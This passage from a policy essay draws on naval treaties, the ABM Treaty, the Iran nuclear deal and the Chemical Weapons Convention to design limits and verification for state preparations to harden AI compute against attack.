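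The powers chose the freeze, and it seems to have held fairly well. American admirals complained that it crippled their ability to defend the Philippines, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In 1925 the head of the navy proposed compensating for the missing bases with longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft, so the limit pushed the navy towards weapons that needed bases less. The United States may not have built many more bases without the freeze. At the 1936 meeting, an admiral pointed out that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and a general called the islands indefensible.

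The lack of inspection also hurt Japan. According to *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia*, Japan was so secretive about the Pacific islands it had taken from Germany that other countries feared it was building strongholds there. Historians have found little sign of serious fortification on those islands before the naval treaties ended, but Japan had no good way to prove this at the time, even if it had wanted to.

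### Japan's convertible ships

The 1922 treaty's cap covered only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, to stay outside it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the cap to carriers of any size. Japan responded by building naval support ships that it could later convert into carriers.

The London treaty exempted such ships from its limits if they met certain conditions, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists in full. An exempt support ship could not have armour or torpedoes, be designed to exceed 20 knots, or carry more than four guns above 3 inches. It could not operate more than three aircraft at sea, and aircraft could not land on it. The parties did not have to notify each other about ships that qualified.

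Japan began building the submarine tender *Taigei* in April 1933. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, it had a speed of 20 knots, four 5-inch guns and three seaplanes, each the maximum the treaty allowed. The ship's diesel engines gave only about half the expected power, so the navy may have wanted a faster ship than the treaty allowed. The treaty limited the speed a ship was designed for, which a foreign observer could not measure.

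Article XIV did not apply to *Taigei*, because it covered merchant ships and *Taigei* belonged to the navy. It did not apply to Japan's convertible liners either, because they came after the treaty had ended. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later, along with the London limits. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the text of a 1936 successor that Japan did not sign, mentions that both were about to expire.

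A Japanese shipping company ordered the liners *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* in late 1938, and the navy paid 60% of the building costs. In return, the design included a double hull, a strengthened main deck, tanks for aviation fuel, and room for hangars and aircraft lifts. Much of this would probably have violated Article XIV two years earlier.

| Ship | Built as | Construction began | Treaty position | Time to convert |
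|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taigei* | Submarine tender | April 1933 | Exempt under the London treaty if it met the conditions | Over 11 months |
| *Chitose* | Seaplane tender | November 1934 | Entered service in 1938, after the limits ended | About 11 months |
| *Tsurugizaki* | Submarine tender | December 1934 | Entered service in 1939, after the limits ended | About a year |
| *Kashiwara Maru* | Liner | March 1939 | No limits in force | About 15 months |
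| *Izumo Maru* | Liner | November 1939 | No limits in force | About 18 months |

The navy expected to convert *Taigei* in three months. Its workers started in December 1941 and finished at the end of November 1942, after replacing the diesels with steam turbines. An American bomb hit the ship in April, but the work was already about a month late. The times for the liners run from the day the navy bought them, before either had been launched, so they include finishing the ships as well as converting them.

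Even so, preparation saved a lot of time, because a purpose-built Japanese carrier of the period took about three years or more to build. *Tsurugizaki*, *Chitose* and their two sister ships also gave Japan about 45,000 tons of carriers, more than half of its old allowance of 81,000.

The quality of the converted ships was less impressive. *Taigei* became a slow, weak carrier that spent most of the war ferrying aircraft and training pilots. *Tsurugizaki*, renamed *Shōhō*, sank in its first battle. *Kashiwara Maru* was more useful and fought in several battles. In 1941, the United States turned an ordinary cargo ship into the small escort carrier *Long Island* in about three months. It was slower than the Japanese conversions and carried fewer aircraft, so the time needed to produce a carrier depended heavily on what counted as one. Breakout time for AI similarly depends on what counts as a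 significant amount of compute.

The convertible ships are weak evidence that arms agreements need strict enforcement, although people who doubted nuclear arms control in the early Cold War cited the naval treaties as proof of this. Most of the ships appear to have been legal, so inspectors enforcing the rules as written would have had to allow them. A wider definition and a longer treaty would have done more than stricter enforcement to limit such ships.

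### How the ABM Treaty defined a "base"

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against each other's missiles. This is the closest precedent for a vulnerability agreement, because both countries chose to stay exposed. Each could defend two areas, with 100 interceptors in each, until a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area. Each could also have 15 launchers at test ranges, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

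A factory can turn out missile interceptors fairly quickly once the design works, but a large radar takes years to build. A country that already had the radars could therefore add the rest of a missile defence quickly. In Article I of the treaty, each party promised not to deploy a national missile defence and "not to provide a base for such a defense" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to President Nixon, said that this would rule out even radars built for other purposes if they could support a national defence.

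"A base" could mean almost anything, so the parties added narrower rules:

- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, where they would be little use for defending the interior.
- Other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, could not exceed a set power and size outside the permitted defence areas and test ranges.
- A launcher could not fire more than one missile at a time or have an automatic or similar system for rapid reloading.
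- Neither party could deploy missile defences abroad or give them to other states, and the parties understood this to include blueprints.

The limit on radars is the most precise of these. FAS, a group of scientists that works on arms control, publishes the wording, which sets the maximum at three million and defines

potential = average emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres).

A radar with an antenna of 100 square metres would reach the limit at 30 kilowatts. The limit came from the agreed potential of the smaller of two large radars that the United States was building in North Dakota for missile defence, so the negotiators knew that a radar of that size could serve that purpose. Radars for tracking objects in space or for monitoring treaties were exempt, however large they were.

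The treaty also counted components that were under construction, under repair or mothballed, so a party could not store extra interceptor launchers and claim they were no longer part of a missile defence. A vulnerability agreement would need similar wording to cover chips in warehouses.

Both countries checked compliance with the treaty from a distance, mainly with satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things, but they did not have to change their usual building practices. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met to discuss doubts about compliance.

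The ban on rapid reloading was hard to apply because the treaty did not define "rapid". In 1985 the US government judged the evidence on Soviet reloading to be ambiguous, and the question remained unresolved.

The treaty left a bigger gap by banning new early-warning radars in other countries but not existing ones. The United States had two, in Greenland and Britain, and replaced them with phased-array radars in 1987 and 1992, despite Soviet protests. After leaving the treaty in 2002, it upgraded both again and connected them to a new national missile defence. The treaty's negotiators had foreseen that a radar built to give warning could later serve as a base for a defence.

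The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal in December 2001 and lowered its first new interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, about 31 months later. Six months' notice was tolerable because so much work remained when the notice period ended. In the worked example, a state with a finished cavern, connected power and stored chips would need only 10 months to harden its AI compute.

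### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction in the Krasnoyarsk region of central Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Its location and orientation were wrong for an early-warning radar.

The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere and at any size. American analysts did not believe this, because the building looked like a known early-warning radar at Pechora, in northern Russia, and faced the right way to spot missiles from submarines in the North Pacific. But a large radar can often do both jobs, and satellite pictures could not show which one the Soviets intended. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly"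 a violation in January 1984 and dropped the qualification a year later.

The dispute went on for years. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar, and the following month it suspended construction. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to make the site an international centre for space research. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, and a month later told the Soviet parliament that it was an open violation of the treaty. Workers began taking it apart in 1990.

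Soviet officials later explained that their early-warning network had a gap in the north-east, and that a legal site there would have meant building on remote permafrost at much greater expense. The Soviet Union seems to have broken the treaty to save money, and nobody has found good evidence that the radar was the first step towards a national defence. American officials had reason to fear that it was, since the treaty's drafters had worried about exactly that kind of radar.

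The Soviet Union lost an expensive radar that never worked. Both countries lost some of the trust that the treaty depended on, and American critics of arms control cited Krasnoyarsk for the rest of the decade. (The Reagan administration was meanwhile promoting a looser reading of the treaty, which would have permitted more testing of its own space-based defences.)

More than six years passed between the radar's discovery and the admission. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished, and a working defence would also have needed many more radars and thousands of interceptors. A rival with 9 months to respond to an AI breakout would not have time for such a long dispute over the purpose of a cavern.

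### The one-year target in the Iran nuclear deal

American negotiators in the Iran talks worked from a target for "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated it at two or three months and wanted it to be at least a year for at least the next ten years. Breakout time did not include the work of building the bomb itself.

Centrifuges enrich uranium, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. In outline,

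breakout time = separative work needed ÷ separative work the centrifuges can do in a year.

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work if a state starts with natural uranium, but only about 1,500 if it starts with uranium already enriched to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, did roughly 0.9 units a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running, which together could do about 9,000 units a year. It also had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so it would have needed about two months to do the remaining 1,500 units.

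The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1s and to keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, about a quarter of what one bomb requires. Iran would have had to start from natural uranium for the other three quarters:

work needed = ¼ × 1,500 + ¾ × 5,400 = 4,425 units.

The permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year, so breakout would have taken just under 12 months. Time to rearrange the equipment would have added a little more. The same arithmetic shows what each limit would have achieved without the other:

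| | Large uranium stock | Stock capped at 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 centrifuges running | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges running | 4 months | 12 months |

Neither limit alone would have brought the time needed close to a year. The stock determined how much work Iran had left and the centrifuges determined how fast it went, so the effects of the two limits multiplied. On the home route for AI compute, by contrast, digging, power and chips run in parallel, so a limit on the slowest can be enough. Negotiators therefore need to know how the steps combine before they can tell how many limits they need.

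Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges but was not running all of them, and switching on the idle ones would have cut the original two months to about one. Under the deal, Iran removed roughly 13,000 centrifuges and stored them at Natanz under IAEA seals and cameras. It could use a stored centrifuge only to replace one that had failed. Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

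The checks on Iran were far more intrusive than those in the other two agreements. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, monitored the production of centrifuge parts, and followed uranium from the mine onwards. A committee had to approve Iran's purchases of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

The agreement's terms had two weaknesses. Iran could continue some research on better centrifuges, and many of the limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero once Iran was free to install the better centrifuges.

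### How quickly Iran undid the limits

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Fourteen months later, in July 2019, Iran exceeded the limit on its uranium stock and then the limit on enrichment. In November it started enriching again at Fordow. By January 2021, about 18 months after Iran's first breach, most of the extra time had gone. Antony Blinken, who was about to become secretary of state, put the breakout time at three or four months.

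The time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb kept falling. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which leaves very little work to reach weapons grade. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough in about 12 days. That was much shorter than before the deal, partly because of the 60% stock and partly because Iran had learned to build and run better centrifuges. Engineers keep that knowledge even when an agreement locks up the machines.

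Iran could take the centrifuges out of storage as soon as it stopped cooperating. In 2021 it installed about a thousand of a more advanced type, many of which had probably been in storage since the deal began. The Washington treaty was stricter about surplus equipment. Navies could convert a few of the warships they gave up, but they had to make the rest unusable within 6 months and sink or scrap them within 18 months. No government will destroy millions of dollars' worth of working AI chips for an agreement that might collapse in three years, so sealed storage is probably the best that negotiators could get.

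Iran also cut back the inspections. It stopped sharing camera recordings in February 2021 and removed many cameras in June 2022, so the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made. New cameras could not show what Iran had made in the meantime. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness, because a one-year gap in the records would leave doubts about every chip made that year.

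### What carries over to AI compute

The rules that worked best covered large objects that took years to build. American satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar long before it could operate, and they would probably detect a big excavation or a new high-voltage line just as easily. Stored chips are more like interceptors, which a factory can make out of sight.

Exemptions based on purpose caused trouble. If an AI agreement exempted government archives or disaster-recovery sites, as the ABM Treaty exempted space tracking, the owner of any disputed cavern would claim that it was one of these. Exemptions with numerical limits, like the London treaty's for support ships, are easier to judge, but builders will go right up to the limits, as *Taigei* shows. Negotiators should therefore calculate breakout time by assuming that every exempt site is as large and has as much power as the rules allow.

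Rules also have to cover an object regardless of who owns it or what it is called. Article XIV covered only merchant ships, so it left out a naval tender with much the same potential. A limit on "AI data centres" could leave out a weather service's supercomputer hall or a telephone exchange under a mountain.

Untried conversions tend to run late, as *Taigei*'s did against its three-month plan, and an agreement could make use of that. The ABM Treaty did so to some extent by banning tests of ordinary air-defence missiles against strategic missiles, which left both countries less sure that a conversion would work. An AI agreement could ban even small trials of AI chips under rock. A state that had never practised cooling chips there might plan for 10 months of fit-out and need 20. Neither the state nor its rival could be sure in advance whether the work would run late.

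The biggest difference between these agreements and one on AI compute is commercial demand for the things on the list.

| What the earlier agreement limited | Commercial demand then | AI counterpart | Commercial demand now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing liners for weapons | Almost none without a navy subsidy | Heavy power and cooling at underground sites | Small, but growing since the strikes of 2026 |
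| Large phased-array radars | Almost none | Large caverns | Large, from mines, metros and hydropower |
| Bases on Pacific islands | Little | Data centres abroad | Very large |
| Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Small, because Russia fuelled Iran's only power reactor | AI chips | Enormous |

Iran could give up about two thirds of its centrifuges without reducing its electricity supply. Cutting the American stock of AI chips by the same share at the end of 2025 would have removed more than 9 million of 14 million H100-equivalents. The committee that approved Iran's purchases handled a few dozen requests in its first years, whereas one supplier of AI chips now ships 2 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. A committee that tried to examine each chip sale would either approve nearly all of them with little scrutiny or bring the industry to a halt.

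The siting rule for early-warning radars suggests a better approach. It let a country build any number of these radars, but only where they would contribute little to a national defence. An AI agreement could likewise set no limit on chips or total power supply, but require both to be kept away from thick rock. This would hardly affect most of the industry, because ordinary data centres are already above ground.

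Krasnoyarsk also shows how this kind of rule can fail, since the Soviet Union broke it when the legal site turned out to be more expensive. Legal sites for AI compute have usually been cheaper, so most companies would have complied anyway. But owners within range of hostile drones now also have to count the cost of losing the building, and some of them may find it cheaper to build inside a mountain.

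## Drafting the limits and checking them

A usable list of limits has to specify what a site owner must count, how much is too much and when to report it. There seems to be no such published list for AI preparations, but negotiators could borrow from two texts. One is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. It goes well beyond a vulnerability agreement, but its rules on declarations, inspections and breaches would transfer fairly easily. The other is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which covers factories that can make either weapons or ordinary products. A cavern that can hold either archives or AI chips poses a similar problem.

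### Five forms of rule

Negotiators can write a limit as a ban, a ceiling, a duty to notify, a duty to use monitored storage or a general test of purpose. Bans and ceilings lengthen breakout time. Notification and monitored storage don't, but they help the rival notice a breakout sooner.

A ban suits things with almost no ordinary use, such as trials of AI chips under rock or legal immunity for a large foreign site. Inspectors don't have to measure anything, because a single example is a breach. A ceiling is more realistic for things every economy needs, such as chips and megawatts. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's governing council cap yearly production of AI chips, so that no party could build up a stock and move quickly after withdrawing. A vulnerability agreement could cap the number of uninstalled chips rather than production.

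Notification burdens owners the least, but a state that had decided to break out probably wouldn't send the report, so notification works best for things the rival can also see, such as digging. Monitored storage suits valuable goods that owners refuse to destroy, such as chips and spare transformers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't lower its count by calling some chips scrap.

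Each of these rules covers only what its drafters thought of, and a general test of purpose can cover the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory can plausibly claim a medical purpose for a few grams of a nerve agent, but not for a tonne. The convention also lists particular chemicals, but only to establish which ones inspectors monitor, and the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed.

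An AI agreement could combine the two in the same way, using numbers for routine cases and a general clause to forbid any space, power supply, chip stock or hosting right whose type or size did not fit its stated use. The clause would prohibit a telephone exchange with cooling for 50 megawatts, even if nobody had thought to list telephone exchanges. But it could also cause disputes about purpose like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which lasted for years, so the parties should use it only where the list has a gap.

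### The chemical weapons conversion test

The convention normally requires states to destroy their chemical weapons factories. States declared 97 of them, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most, according to Scher and colleagues. In exceptional cases a state may convert a factory to civilian use, but the OPCW's text requires the converted plant to be "not more capable of being reconverted" into a weapons factory than any other peaceful plant that does not use the most tightly controlled chemicals. The rule therefore limits the head start that a converted plant could give, whatever its owner intends.

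The detailed procedure is in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*:

1. The state submits a conversion plan and explains how it will prevent a "standby" weapons capability.
2. Inspectors visit within 90 days of the request and recommend conditions.
3. The member states decide whether to approve the conversion. If one of them objects, they consult for up to 90 days.
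4. The owner destroys the specialised equipment and removes every feature that distinguishes the building from an ordinary one.
5. For the next 10 years, inspectors can enter at any time, and the state reports annually on what the plant does.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* includes underground structures in its definition of a specialised building, so a factory in a tunnel has to meet the same conditions.

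A related rule in the OPCW text effectively limits breakout time. It allowed a state to temporarily turn a weapons factory into a plant for destroying chemical weapons, but only if restarting weapons production there would take at least as long as at a factory that was closed and under maintenance.

For caverns, a comparison with "any other" site would be risky, because ordinary underground sites are changing. If Russia puts its most important new data centres in bunkers, heavy power and cooling under rock could become normal, and nearly every cavern would pass. A fixed period is safer. Suppose the parties agree that turning any large chamber into a working AI site must take at least 15 months, which is the 9-month warning time plus 6 months for error. A state can take chips from its exposed sites, so

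conversion time = time to bring in power + fit-out.

An archive in an American cavern would need 40 months, 30 for power and 10 for the remaining work, and would pass easily. The same archive in China, where power might take 6 months, would need 16 and still pass. An empty hydropower hall with its power line already connected would need only 10 months and fail. Its owner could pass by leaving the line unbuilt until the turbines were ready.

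The weak point is the estimate of fit-out time. If that estimate fell from 10 months to 5, the Chinese archive would need only 11 months and would fail too. The parties would therefore have to agree on standard durations in advance, or their engineers would disagree about every disputed cavern.

### A sample schedule

The thresholds below are illustrative. "Protectable" sites are those that already have thick rock overhead or could easily get it.

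| Preparation | Unit | Illustrative threshold | Civil exemption | Means of checking | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Square metres of connected floor under thick rock | Report anything above 2,000 before digging starts, and install cooling only for the declared load | Working mines and metros report once, then only changes | Satellites, drawings, visits | Many chambers just below 2,000, and occupied halls that an owner can clear quickly |
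| Power | Spare megawatts that equipment can carry at or near protectable sites | 25 per country | Loads the owner cannot switch off, such as mine pumps | Equipment ratings, sealed meters, visits | Mobile generators |
| Chips | H100-equivalents not yet installed | 25,000 per country, with any excess in sealed, exposed storage | Repair spares, and chips due at a named exposed site within three months | Factory records, serial numbers, random crate checks | Chips made before tracking, and chips taken from working sites |
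| Hosting | H100-equivalents that a state or its companies can claim abroad, including options | 25,000 more than at signature, and no immunity above 1 megawatt | Ordinary cloud use with no reserved capacity or priority | Separate declarations by host and tenant | Secret promises of priority |

A limit in one row can partly cover a gap in another. An owner would not have to report twenty chambers of 1,900 square metres each, which could together hold 95 megawatts of equipment at 2.5 kilowatts per square metre. But the chambers would still share the national limit of 25 spare megawatts.

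The check in the hosting row is based on the OPCW text, which requires a state to report chemical weapons factories that another state has on its territory. If Malaysia declared 40,000 H100-equivalents reserved for Chinese companies and China declared 15,000, inspectors could start by investigating the difference. The check would not catch a host and tenant that agreed to declare the same false number.

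The schedule has to be safe even when a state uses every allowance. Such a state could run about 19,000 H100s under rock on its 25 spare megawatts, and another 25,000 H100-equivalents abroad. Together that is about 44,000, less than half of the 100,000 that might matter in a breakout. (It leaves out foreign data centres that existed at signature, which a cautious rival would count as protected already.)

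To go further at home, the state could empty a food store for space and take chips from exposed sites, but it would have to wait for power. If fit-out were quick, it might need only 11 months, like the owner of the Chinese archive, which is two more than the rival needs. The schedule limits cooling to prevent such a quick fit-out, because without big pipes and pumps most of the work remains.

### Inspecting things that are switched off

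Most proposals for checking AI agreements concern computers in operation. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors and six include inspections of suspected sites, but no category specifically covers empty caverns or options on foreign capacity.

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for cases where thousands of AI chips run for months. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But the technical layers have nothing to measure in an empty cavern, and the other three depend on people, so they could fail together if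 only a few loyal officials knew the plan.

| Tool | Running chips | Boxed chips | Empty halls and idle substations | Unsigned contracts and plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features and network taps | Yes, after more research | No | No | No |
| Power and heat sensors | Yes, after more research | No | Show only that nothing is running | No |
| Satellites | Large sites | No | During construction, but much less afterwards | No |
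| Site visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Most of the tools that work on idle equipment are ready to use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, most verification methods need years of research, but inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to them, but this wouldn't work for a chip stored in a box.

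Licences might be an exception. Scher and colleagues suggest building locks into new chips that would disable the chips unless several parties kept approving their use. A new chip from a secret warehouse would then be useless without the rival's approval. The draft cites an estimate that chip controls secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and chips already in storage would not have them.

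Declarations would give inspectors a record to compare a room with. For a chemical weapons factory, the OPCW text requires a site diagram, an inventory of buildings, equipment and spare parts, and the dates of major modifications. The state must also declare the plant's production capacity, regardless of how much it actually produced. A cavern's design information could likewise include its floor plan, the depth of the rock, the width of the entrances, and the maximum capacity of its power and cooling equipment. If inspectors found a new metre-wide pipe that was missing from the declaration, they could flag the discrepancy without having to work out what the pipe was for.

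Scher and colleagues would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The convention allows 48 hours' notice for routine visits to former weapons factories. Short notice is essential for chips, which trucks can remove overnight. Nobody can hide a cavern or a large substation in a week, so a week's notice would be enough for those and disrupt their owners less.

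Under the draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the agreement of the whole governing council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, which is a serious weakness. The convention instead gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. A vulnerability agreement should give each party a yearly quota of inspections that it can use without the other's consent. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year per country is about right, since the earlier example of 200 projects produced about 23 alarms.

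Whistleblowers may be the only source of information about an unsigned contract. The draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer asylum. It would not pay informants, partly because that could look like paying citizens to betray their country. Numerical limits make it easier to report latent preparations, because an engineer can report that someone ordered 60 megawatts of cooling for an archive without knowing why the archive needs it.

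### Preparations made before signature

A state that expected limits could dig before signing, since two years of talks would be long enough to excavate a 100-megawatt chamber. The parties could discourage this by setting the baseline at the day the talks began, so that anything finished afterwards counted against the limits. Archived satellite pictures would show roughly when most of the digging happened, but not when chips were delivered.

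The convention reaches back much further. Members had 30 days to declare any chemical weapons factories they had owned at any time since 1 January 1946, including those already in civilian use. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for a full register of chips. They also describe a staged version in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be registered within 10 days, and sites with more than 10,000 would follow 30 days later. Stages would suit inspectors, who could not visit every site at once, but would also give a cheat more time to hide smaller stocks.

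Declaring an old cavern doesn't slow its conversion, but cutting the road and rail routes for heavy transport would. The OPCW procedure for closing a chemical weapons factory includes this step, along with disconnecting utilities and blocking pipes. It would work well on a disused mine, because a large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes and needs a strong road. The owner could rebuild the road, but the work would take time and would be visible to satellites. A working mine needs its road, so the parties would have to rely on the power limit there.

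### Lists that double as target maps

An attacker who obtained a complete declaration would know where each site was and which transformer to hit. After the strikes of 2026, governments and companies will treat this as a real risk.

The objection is weaker than it sounds between the parties themselves, because they have already accepted exposure. Scher and colleagues favour concentrating chips in declared places partly because others could disable them more easily there. They think intelligence agencies can probably already find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration would give the United States or China little new information about the other's largest sites, but more about small or underground ones and their weak points. That information would shorten the time a rival needs to respond to a breakout, but it would also make a surprise attack easier.

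Leaks to third parties are the bigger danger. A list of American data centres in the Gulf would have been useful to Iran. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a separate, classified agreement for exchanging coordinates and site diagrams, and an AI agreement could do the same. The parties could also exchange encrypted lists and unlock one entry at a time when an inspector asked to visit. Neither side could then alter its list unnoticed, and a thief would learn very little from a stolen list. However, the inspecting side would have to know enough to ask about the right entry.

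Military bunkers would remain the hardest case. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though it notes that treating sites differently could seem unfair. For a command bunker, a sealed power meter outside the fence might be enough, since a site that can draw only 5 megawatts can't run much AI. Inspectors would also need to rule out large generators and fuel stores, which many bunkers have.

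### Private owners and commercial secrets

Private companies own most of the large American AI sites. Companies also own many Chinese sites, but Beijing can direct them without a public order. A rule that covered only a government's own preparations would therefore be easy to avoid. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes each state responsible for weapons factories "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control", whoever owns them. It also requires each state to pass criminal laws that bind people and companies on its territory, and its citizens abroad. If an AI agreement used similar wording, no one would have to prove who had ordered the preparations.

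Complying would be legally harder for Washington than for Beijing. Congress would have to pass a law, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the government would owe compensation if it took private property. An owner could also demand a search warrant, which could use up much of a 24-hour deadline. But American permits, company accounts and lawsuits are often public, so Beijing could check much of what Washington declared. Washington would have fewer public records to check a Chinese declaration against and might want more inspections, which Beijing would probably call unfair. Equal inspection quotas are easier to defend, and each side could use its inspections where it had the most doubt.

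Companies would also worry about their secrets. Much of the work by Baker and colleagues is about checking AI models, data and code without exposing them. Inspectors of preparations don't need to see any of these, only floor areas, megawatts, chip counts and the size of hosting contracts. But those figures could still reveal a company's expansion plans, which are valuable to competitors and to anyone selling land nearby.

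Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both governments, so Chinese officials would see American companies' declarations. In a vulnerability agreement, the staff could instead report national totals and release details only for sites that seemed to break a limit. The two governments would then have to trust the staff's totals, which they may be unwilling to do. Letting each side recheck a random sample of sites would be a reasonable compromise.

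### Plans and trained crews

Some preparations leave nothing to inspect, such as finishing engineering drawings, drafting hosting contracts without signing them, and training crews to install cooling underground. If these shortened fit-out from 10 months to 7, an otherwise unprepared state would need 37 months instead of 40 to harden its compute, which hardly matters. But a state that also had its tunnels, power and chips ready would need 7 months instead of 10, and a rival that needs 9 months to respond would be too late.

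A ban on drawings would be impossible to check, and engineers need similar drawings for ordinary projects. Monitoring people is not much more promising. Scher and colleagues propose tracking where certain AI researchers work, which is conceivable because the top companies employ only about 5,000. There are far more tunnellers, electricians and cooling engineers, and most of them never work on AI. The parties should therefore assume that every state has good plans and trained crews, and use the shorter fit-out time when they set the limits on power and tunnels.

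### Revising the thresholds

A limit in megawatts has to fall as chips become more efficient. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues schedules a review conference every three years, while the Chemical Weapons Convention normally has one every five. The draft also lets the head of the technical staff change some thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so either could block approval of a stricter limit and let it lapse.

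A formula would avoid the veto:

power limit = agreed compute limit ÷ computing power per megawatt of the best available chips.

If the parties agreed on 19,000 H100-equivalents, the power limit would be about 25 megawatts with H100s and about 9 with the newer hardware planned for OpenAI's site in Texas. The power limit would fall automatically each year unless both parties agreed to stop it. Owners would need time, perhaps six months, to disconnect equipment that no longer complied. The compute limit might also have to fall as better algorithms got more out of each chip, but nobody can measure that improvement precisely enough for a formula, so the parties would still have to negotiate those reductions.

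Lower limits are also harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of enforcement. If the power limit dropped below 10 megawatts, the parties would depend much more on inspections and chip records.

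### Steps after a breach

Many breaches would probably be late reports or miscounted chips, so the response should begin by asking the state for an explanation. Scher and colleagues would give the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 5 days to explain. If the explanation is poor, an inspection should follow. A guilty state may refuse to admit inspectors, but Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation.

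The next step would be to set a deadline for correcting the violation. The owner might have to remove a transformer, move chips into sealed storage or cancel a hosting option. Until then, the state could lose its other allowances and have to accept permanent monitors at the site. The agreement should not let the rival build the same thing in return, because both sides would then be closer to breaking out.

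Penalties come after that. Except in an emergency, the draft lists several to use before force: extra restrictions, surrender of AI hardware, trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China can each block decisions in the treaty's council and resolutions in the Security Council, so the realistic penalties are those that one government can impose alone. For example, Washington could stop chip sales, and Beijing could stop exporting rare earths.

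Questions, inspections and penalties all have to happen before the rival would need to begin a forceful response. Suppose a fully prepared state needs 10 months to break out, and its rival needs 2 months to respond by force. If the rival notices after 1 month, it has 7 months for these steps, but only 2 if it notices after 6 months. Under the convention's slower procedure, a member can wait 60 days for a doubt to be resolved and up to 30 more for a special meeting, which is too long in the second case. Complaints about sites that already have heavy power should therefore go straight to inspection.

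A state might also leave the agreement lawfully. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, which is longer than the rival's 9-month warning time. They would also make the departing state give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, but a state that was leaving to build more would be unlikely to agree to that. They also mention keeping important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew. Foreign hosting would then discourage a breakout instead of making one easier, provided the host was willing to act against the owner.
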